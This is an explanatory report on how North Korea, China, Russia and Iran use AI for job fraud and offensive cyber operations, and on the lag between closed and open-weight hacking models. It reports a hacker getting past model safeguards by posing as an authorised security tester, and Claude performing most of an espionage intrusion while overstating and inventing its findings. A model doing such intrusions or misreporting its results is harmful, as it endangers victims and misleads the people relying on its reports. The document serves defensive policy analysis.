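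38 North describes one job interview that an investigator observed. The worker had got it through a genuine recruiter in Florida, with a company that specialised in AI. During the call, the worker copied the live subtitles into a language model and used its replies to answer technical questions. The interview seemed to go well, and about 20 other companies showed interest in the worker that day, all for jobs in AI development.

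OpenAI and Microsoft described North Korean job fraud in 2025. In August that year, Anthropic reported on North Korean workers who held programming jobs but seemed unable to write code, fix it or communicate professionally without Claude.

Hacking groups use foreign models to write better phishing messages, which trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. Fortune (2025), citing research by Genians, reports that a suspected North Korean group used ChatGPT to draft a South Korean military identity card to make one such message more convincing. According to 38 North, hackers also use models to find errors in their malicious software, and some have generated code with WormGPT, a service that criminals sell to one another. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* reports that state-backed groups use AI-enhanced malware to steal cryptocurrency and defence secrets.

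None of this requires the skills needed to build a model, such as assembling trillions of tokens of data, keeping thousands of chips working together and finding out why a training run has gone wrong. A fraudster needs to know what to ask for and whether the result will fool an employer. The workers in Anthropic's account are an extreme example because they used Claude to make up for skills they did not have, so their success is evidence of Claude's capability.

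The fraud could help North Korea build AI, because some workers seek jobs at AI companies and have their superiors' permission to steal intellectual property. 38 North thinks the stolen material could support research in North Korea. An employee of a small AI company could also learn how to fine-tune a model and run it efficiently. That knowledge would be useful for adapting a Chinese open-weight model, but North Korea would not gain the employer's computing hardware.

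### Claims that North Korea is ahead

Kim Jong Un has made AI a priority for the armed forces, especially for drones. At a ceremony in February 2026, he said that a new 600-millimetre rocket launcher used AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). Kim has an obvious interest in impressing foreign enemies and weapons buyers, but the claim may well be true, because "AI" can mean a small program that helps choose targets or correct a rocket's course. Such a program would not show whether North Korea can train a frontier model.

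The evidence suggests that North Korea is not ahead in building AI. Kimsuky apparently runs downloaded models instead of training its own, and another North Korean group has used Google's Gemini. If the country were ahead, one would expect some sign of it, such as a published model, papers on large training runs or hackers who had stopped using foreign systems. North Korea might hide its best model, but its hackers would have little reason to risk detection by Google or OpenAI if they had a better one at home.

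Large cryptocurrency thefts are not evidence that North Korea has advanced AI. Its hackers were very successful before they made much use of AI, as 38 North points out. The site describes an opportunistic organisation that prefers the easiest route, for example making small changes to open-source software or buying stolen passwords instead of stealing them itself. North Korea may, however, have been faster than most states to turn other people's AI into income from fraud.

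### Russia and Iran

Russia's AI capability falls between China's and North Korea's. The Russian companies Sber and Yandex train general-purpose models, though none close to the frontier. Russian operators also use foreign models. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking espionage group, whose activity matches public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, using Claude against Ukrainian and European targets. An IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry used DeepSeek, which passed the requests to Claude along with working passwords for a government database. Iran looks more like North Korea. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state-backed hackers it tracked, and there is no public sign of an Iranian frontier model. Of these four countries, only China has companies that can supply its armed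 forces with a model near the frontier, but the other three can download the same models.

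## When states gain AI for offensive cyber operations

When a state gains a given ability depends first on where it gets its models, and second on how far its own companies are behind. In September 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the American frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months, but a Chinese state-sponsored group did not have to wait for them to catch up because it was already running an espionage campaign with Claude.

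### A rule for the date

A capability reaches a state on the earliest of three dates:

t = min(t_service, t_open, t_private).

The date on which a state gains AI for offensive cyber operations depends on the route. Its hackers could gain use of a capable American service, a developer could publish an equally capable open-weight model, or a domestic developer could supply one privately. Stealing an American model's weights would be a fourth route, but no case has been publicly confirmed.

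Hackers gain a capability as soon as the fastest route provides it, so closing a slower route does not delay them while a faster one is open. Suppose they could get a capability through an American account after one month, from a Chinese developer after four months and from published weights after five. Closing the accounts would delay them by three months, but stopping only the publication of the weights would not delay them.

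The service date is the day on which hackers can use a model to get the work done. It may come well after the model's release, or not at all, because American companies block many hacking requests. A group that has an account but whose requests Claude refuses has not gained the capability.

### Claude Mythos 5 as an example

Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 represented the frontier in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro later performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks. The dates for that level of ability are:

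| Route | Date | Delay after Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 itself, through Anthropic | No known use by state hackers up to August | Unknown |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, through Moonshot's service | Late October | About four and a half months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published weights | 4 November | About five months |
| A private model from a Chinese developer | Unknown, possibly before late October | Unknown |

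The delay through the open-weight route was therefore about five months for every state. Chinese agencies could have used the model about 11 days sooner as Moonshot's customers, and earlier still if Moonshot shared it before launch. North Korea has no comparable developer, so it would have needed a foreign account or the published weights.

Foreign states do not seem to have gained access to Mythos 5. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, but lifted those controls within weeks. Anthropic says a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, though the company can report only the attempts it noticed.

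OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes the June starting point less certain. It came close to Mythos Preview by the end of April, and Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Because Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, a group that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards could have had nearly the ability of Mythos 5 before it came out. If K3.1 Pro matches only the April models, the open-weight route took about seven months.

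The example also assumes that results on AISI's ranges apply to real networks. Martin quotes AISI's caution that neither of the ranges K3.1 Pro completed "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". The ranges had no cloud services, as Faisal notes, and nobody responded to alarms. If real defenders would stop both models equally often, the delay is still five months, but K3.1 Pro's ability is less useful to an attacker. If Mythos 5 is better at staying hidden, the true delay is longer.

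AISI did not test exploit-writing, so the five-month figure applies only to moving through networks. K3 had done badly at exploit-writing in the July assessment by CAISI and AISI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach the next step up, matching "today's closed weight frontier", during 2027. It responded on 1 December to the news that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest range. Adding the lag AISI usually finds, four to seven months, to that date gives April to July. This estimate is an extrapolation, and it would be wrong if Moonshot or its rivals stopped publishing their best weights.

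### Intrusions already run with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the September 2025 operation, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

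The claim about autonomy drew the most doubt. The Record reported that a study earlier in 2025 by Anthropic and scientists at Carnegie Mellon University found that virtually no popular model could attack several machines on its own. People had to help far more in those tests than in the September attacks. Better models and agent software could explain the difference, but so could an overestimate of how much of the work Claude did.

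Hashnode's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* describes scepticism about Anthropic's account. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) pointed to a critic who wanted "artefacts" that defenders could use to look for the attack on their own networks. Without these, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for much of the account. That is a fair complaint, and Anthropic's September 2026 report does include technical indicators for several other groups.

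Most of the doubts concern how much Claude did, not whether the campaign took place. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the campaign as an apparent experiment in how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security, "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". That description probably fits what state hackers could do with AI in late 2025.

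The second large case, GTG-10007, appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A Chinese-speaking team, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions and companies in education, retail, energy and finance. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

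The team's research on software flaws may matter more than its intrusions. In one month, an automated workflow examined network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's network, and found more than a dozen possible *zero-days*, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Some of these may have been false alarms, but in separate work on a major security product, the team confirmed several unknown flaws in its own laboratory.

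Much of this ran without supervision, and research continued while the operators were away. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, stored records let each session continue from the last, and thirteen agents collected public documents on a schedule.

Anthropic does not attribute GTG-10007 to the Chinese state. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was seeking an offensive hacking job at another. The material the group collected matched the interests of state intelligence, which suggests that it had a customer there or hoped to find one. Anthropic says that the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. This is hard to reconcile with the records taken from Southeast Asia, unless an automated workflow took them.

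Two further cases show other uses of AI:

| Operation | Model | Link to the Chinese state | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | State-sponsored, according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | Claude | None established | About 50 organisations |
| SilkParasite, 2026 | Unknown | Probable, with medium confidence | Central Asian governments |
| DeepSeek campaign, 2026 | DeepSeek | None reported | More than 460 servers |

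Bitdefender, the security company that named SilkParasite, found seven of the group's remote-access tools, five of them previously undocumented. Uren considers the group the first persuasive example of competent spies building AI into disciplined work. The evidence of AI use is indirect. Some of the tools contained leftover test code, and two shared a design despite being written in different programming languages, as if an AI had implemented one specification twice. Bitdefender concedes that this is not conclusive.

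The DeepSeek campaign is the clearest example of an attack using a Chinese model, but few details are public. ThreatCluster, a site that gathers security news, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran it autonomously. The number of servers measures attempts, not successful intrusions.

GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 used Claude, so the lag of Chinese models did not delay them. They needed working accounts and requests that Claude would accept. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, one activist in Europe ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen *API keys*, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. American services gave GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 useful help early, but not access to the strongest hacking models. GTG-10007, for example, used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos.

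Safeguards on ordinary models may not stop routine hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a rather careless hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, because the hacker posed as an authorised security tester. A legitimate tester makes the same requests, so the provider cannot tell the two apart without knowing who the customer is and whether the network's owner has agreed to the test.

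### What distillation changes

The origin of Chinese models affects only two of the three dates. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models' answers, restricting access to those models delays both the models they publish and any they supply privately, but only if the restrictions work. The measures taken in 2026 mostly did not work.

If Moonshot would have reached Mythos 5's level two months later without answers from American models, a complete block on distillation would have moved the open-weight date from 4 November to early January and given defenders seven months instead of five. If Moonshot's own training accounted for nearly all of its progress, the same block might have given defenders two more weeks.

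For hacking, the smaller figure may be more accurate. The Decoder argues that safeguards already prevent rivals from getting the American models' best hacking answers. If so, distilling those abilities was already partly blocked when Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, and the model still arrived on the usual schedule. The argument is weaker because Zhipu collected solutions from a less protected American model, but nobody has shown that Moonshot did the same.

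An identity check that stops a company from collecting millions of answers for distillation can also stop a hacking group from using the model directly. Uren thinks this second benefit is disappearing. He wrote in June that routine hacking no longer required a frontier model, and that the hacker with 14 victims could have done the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. He is probably right about routine work, but restrictions on the strongest models still mattered because nothing equal to Mythos 5 was available for download until November.

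Knowing whether a model was distilled does not help restrict its use once the developer has published the weights. Even if the US government proved that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on Claude's answers, sanctioned the company and closed every account it uses, copies already downloaded would still work. Such pressure can affect only the next release. If it led Moonshot to keep its next model closed, North Korea and criminal groups would lose more than the Chinese military, which could still ask the company for access.

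### Private models on both sides

Public tests compare public models, or restricted ones that developers have let the testers use, and governments may have better models. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in 2025 the NCSC thought only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive models by 2027, while other groups would adapt existing ones.

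The gap between the American and Chinese governments is roughly

public lag + American private lead − Chinese private lead,

where a private lead is how far ahead of its country's public models a government is. With a public lag of five months, an American private lead of three and a Chinese one of one, the real gap is seven months. If the two private leads are the other way round, it is three. Outsiders do not know either number.

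There is some evidence that the United States has a lead in AI abilities that have not been released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. In December 2026 US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Martin writes that the NSA had reportedly pressed the companies to curb such research. On 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. American officials can therefore learn of a new ability before foreign governments do, and customers may never get it. This does not show that American agencies have used any such ability in an attack.

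Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro that wrote exploits better than the version it published, and a Chinese agency could have asked for it. The open-weight release date is therefore the latest date by which China could have gained this ability, and it may have had it earlier.

### Cost, skill and willingness

Renting K3.1 Pro is cheap. AISI's figure of about $42 per successful attack excludes failed attempts, however. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per success is about $140 on the easier network and $420 on the harder one. Costs for other models vary widely. In July, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on an earlier range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

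A state that wants no company to see its requests has to run the model itself. Like K3, K3.1 Pro fills about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 40 would leave some room for the text it is working on. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, they would rent for

40 × $2 × 720 hours ≈ $58,000 a month.

That would pay for more than 1,300 attempts at $42 each through Moonshot's service. Privacy is therefore expensive for a small group, but any state, including North Korea, could easily afford it if it can get the chips.

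Setting up such a system takes engineers who can divide a model among several servers and connect it to hacking tools, which is ordinary work in the AI industry. The expertise to use the results is harder to replace. Uren judged in June that open-weight models could speed up an expert's work but could not run a whole campaign on request. K3.1 Pro's completed attacks on simulated networks have weakened the second claim, at least for unmonitored networks. In 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would bring intrusion within reach of more states and other groups by 2027.

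Even with capable AI, an espionage agency still has to choose targets, avoid exposing its other operations and make sense of what it steals. A government also has to decide whether a destructive attack is worth the retaliation. On a real network, one alarm can end access that took an agency months to gain. Professional spies may therefore be more likely to use AI carefully to build tools, as SilkParasite did, than to hand it an entire intrusion.

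According to Epoch AI, sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is good evidence that a capable model does not immediately lead to widespread destruction, but weak evidence about espionage, because the public does not notice successful spying. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in cyber operations by 2028, well after both could have downloaded K3.1 Pro.

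### The defenders' interval

The same delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have equally capable ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI followed in June with Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

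Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair and install it everywhere within the interval. For example, the five months between Mythos 5 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights are about 150 days. If a software company finds a flaw on day 60 and needs 30 days to repair it, and its customers take 45 days to install the update, they finish on day 135, about two weeks before the interval ends. If the customers take 90 days to install it, they are exposed for a month.

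In practice the last stage is more urgent than this, because publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's September report describes criminals racing to exploit flaws after a patch is released but before everyone has installed it. So customers who delay installing a patch may be in danger even if no attacker has a model that could have found the flaw unaided.

Software companies seem to be using the time well. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The British government also tested frontier models on its own networks. It expanded a planned four-week trial to live government systems, where the models found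 hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

These counts do not measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited, or how many remain. Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the discoveries. This is encouraging, but attackers may be slower to adopt the tools, or defenders may have missed their intrusions.

Organisations are doing less well at installing patches. According to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victim could have patched but did not patch in time. A model that is better at finding unknown flaws does little for an organisation that leaves known ones open. On 1 December, after OpenAI's models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

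The NCSC believes defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the network and can monitor and change it. That advantage is smallest with old equipment that the manufacturer no longer patches. "We can't patch everything," the NCSC's Chichester said, as quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. Owners of such equipment have to use the interval to replace it or isolate it from the rest of the network, either of which usually takes longer than installing an update.
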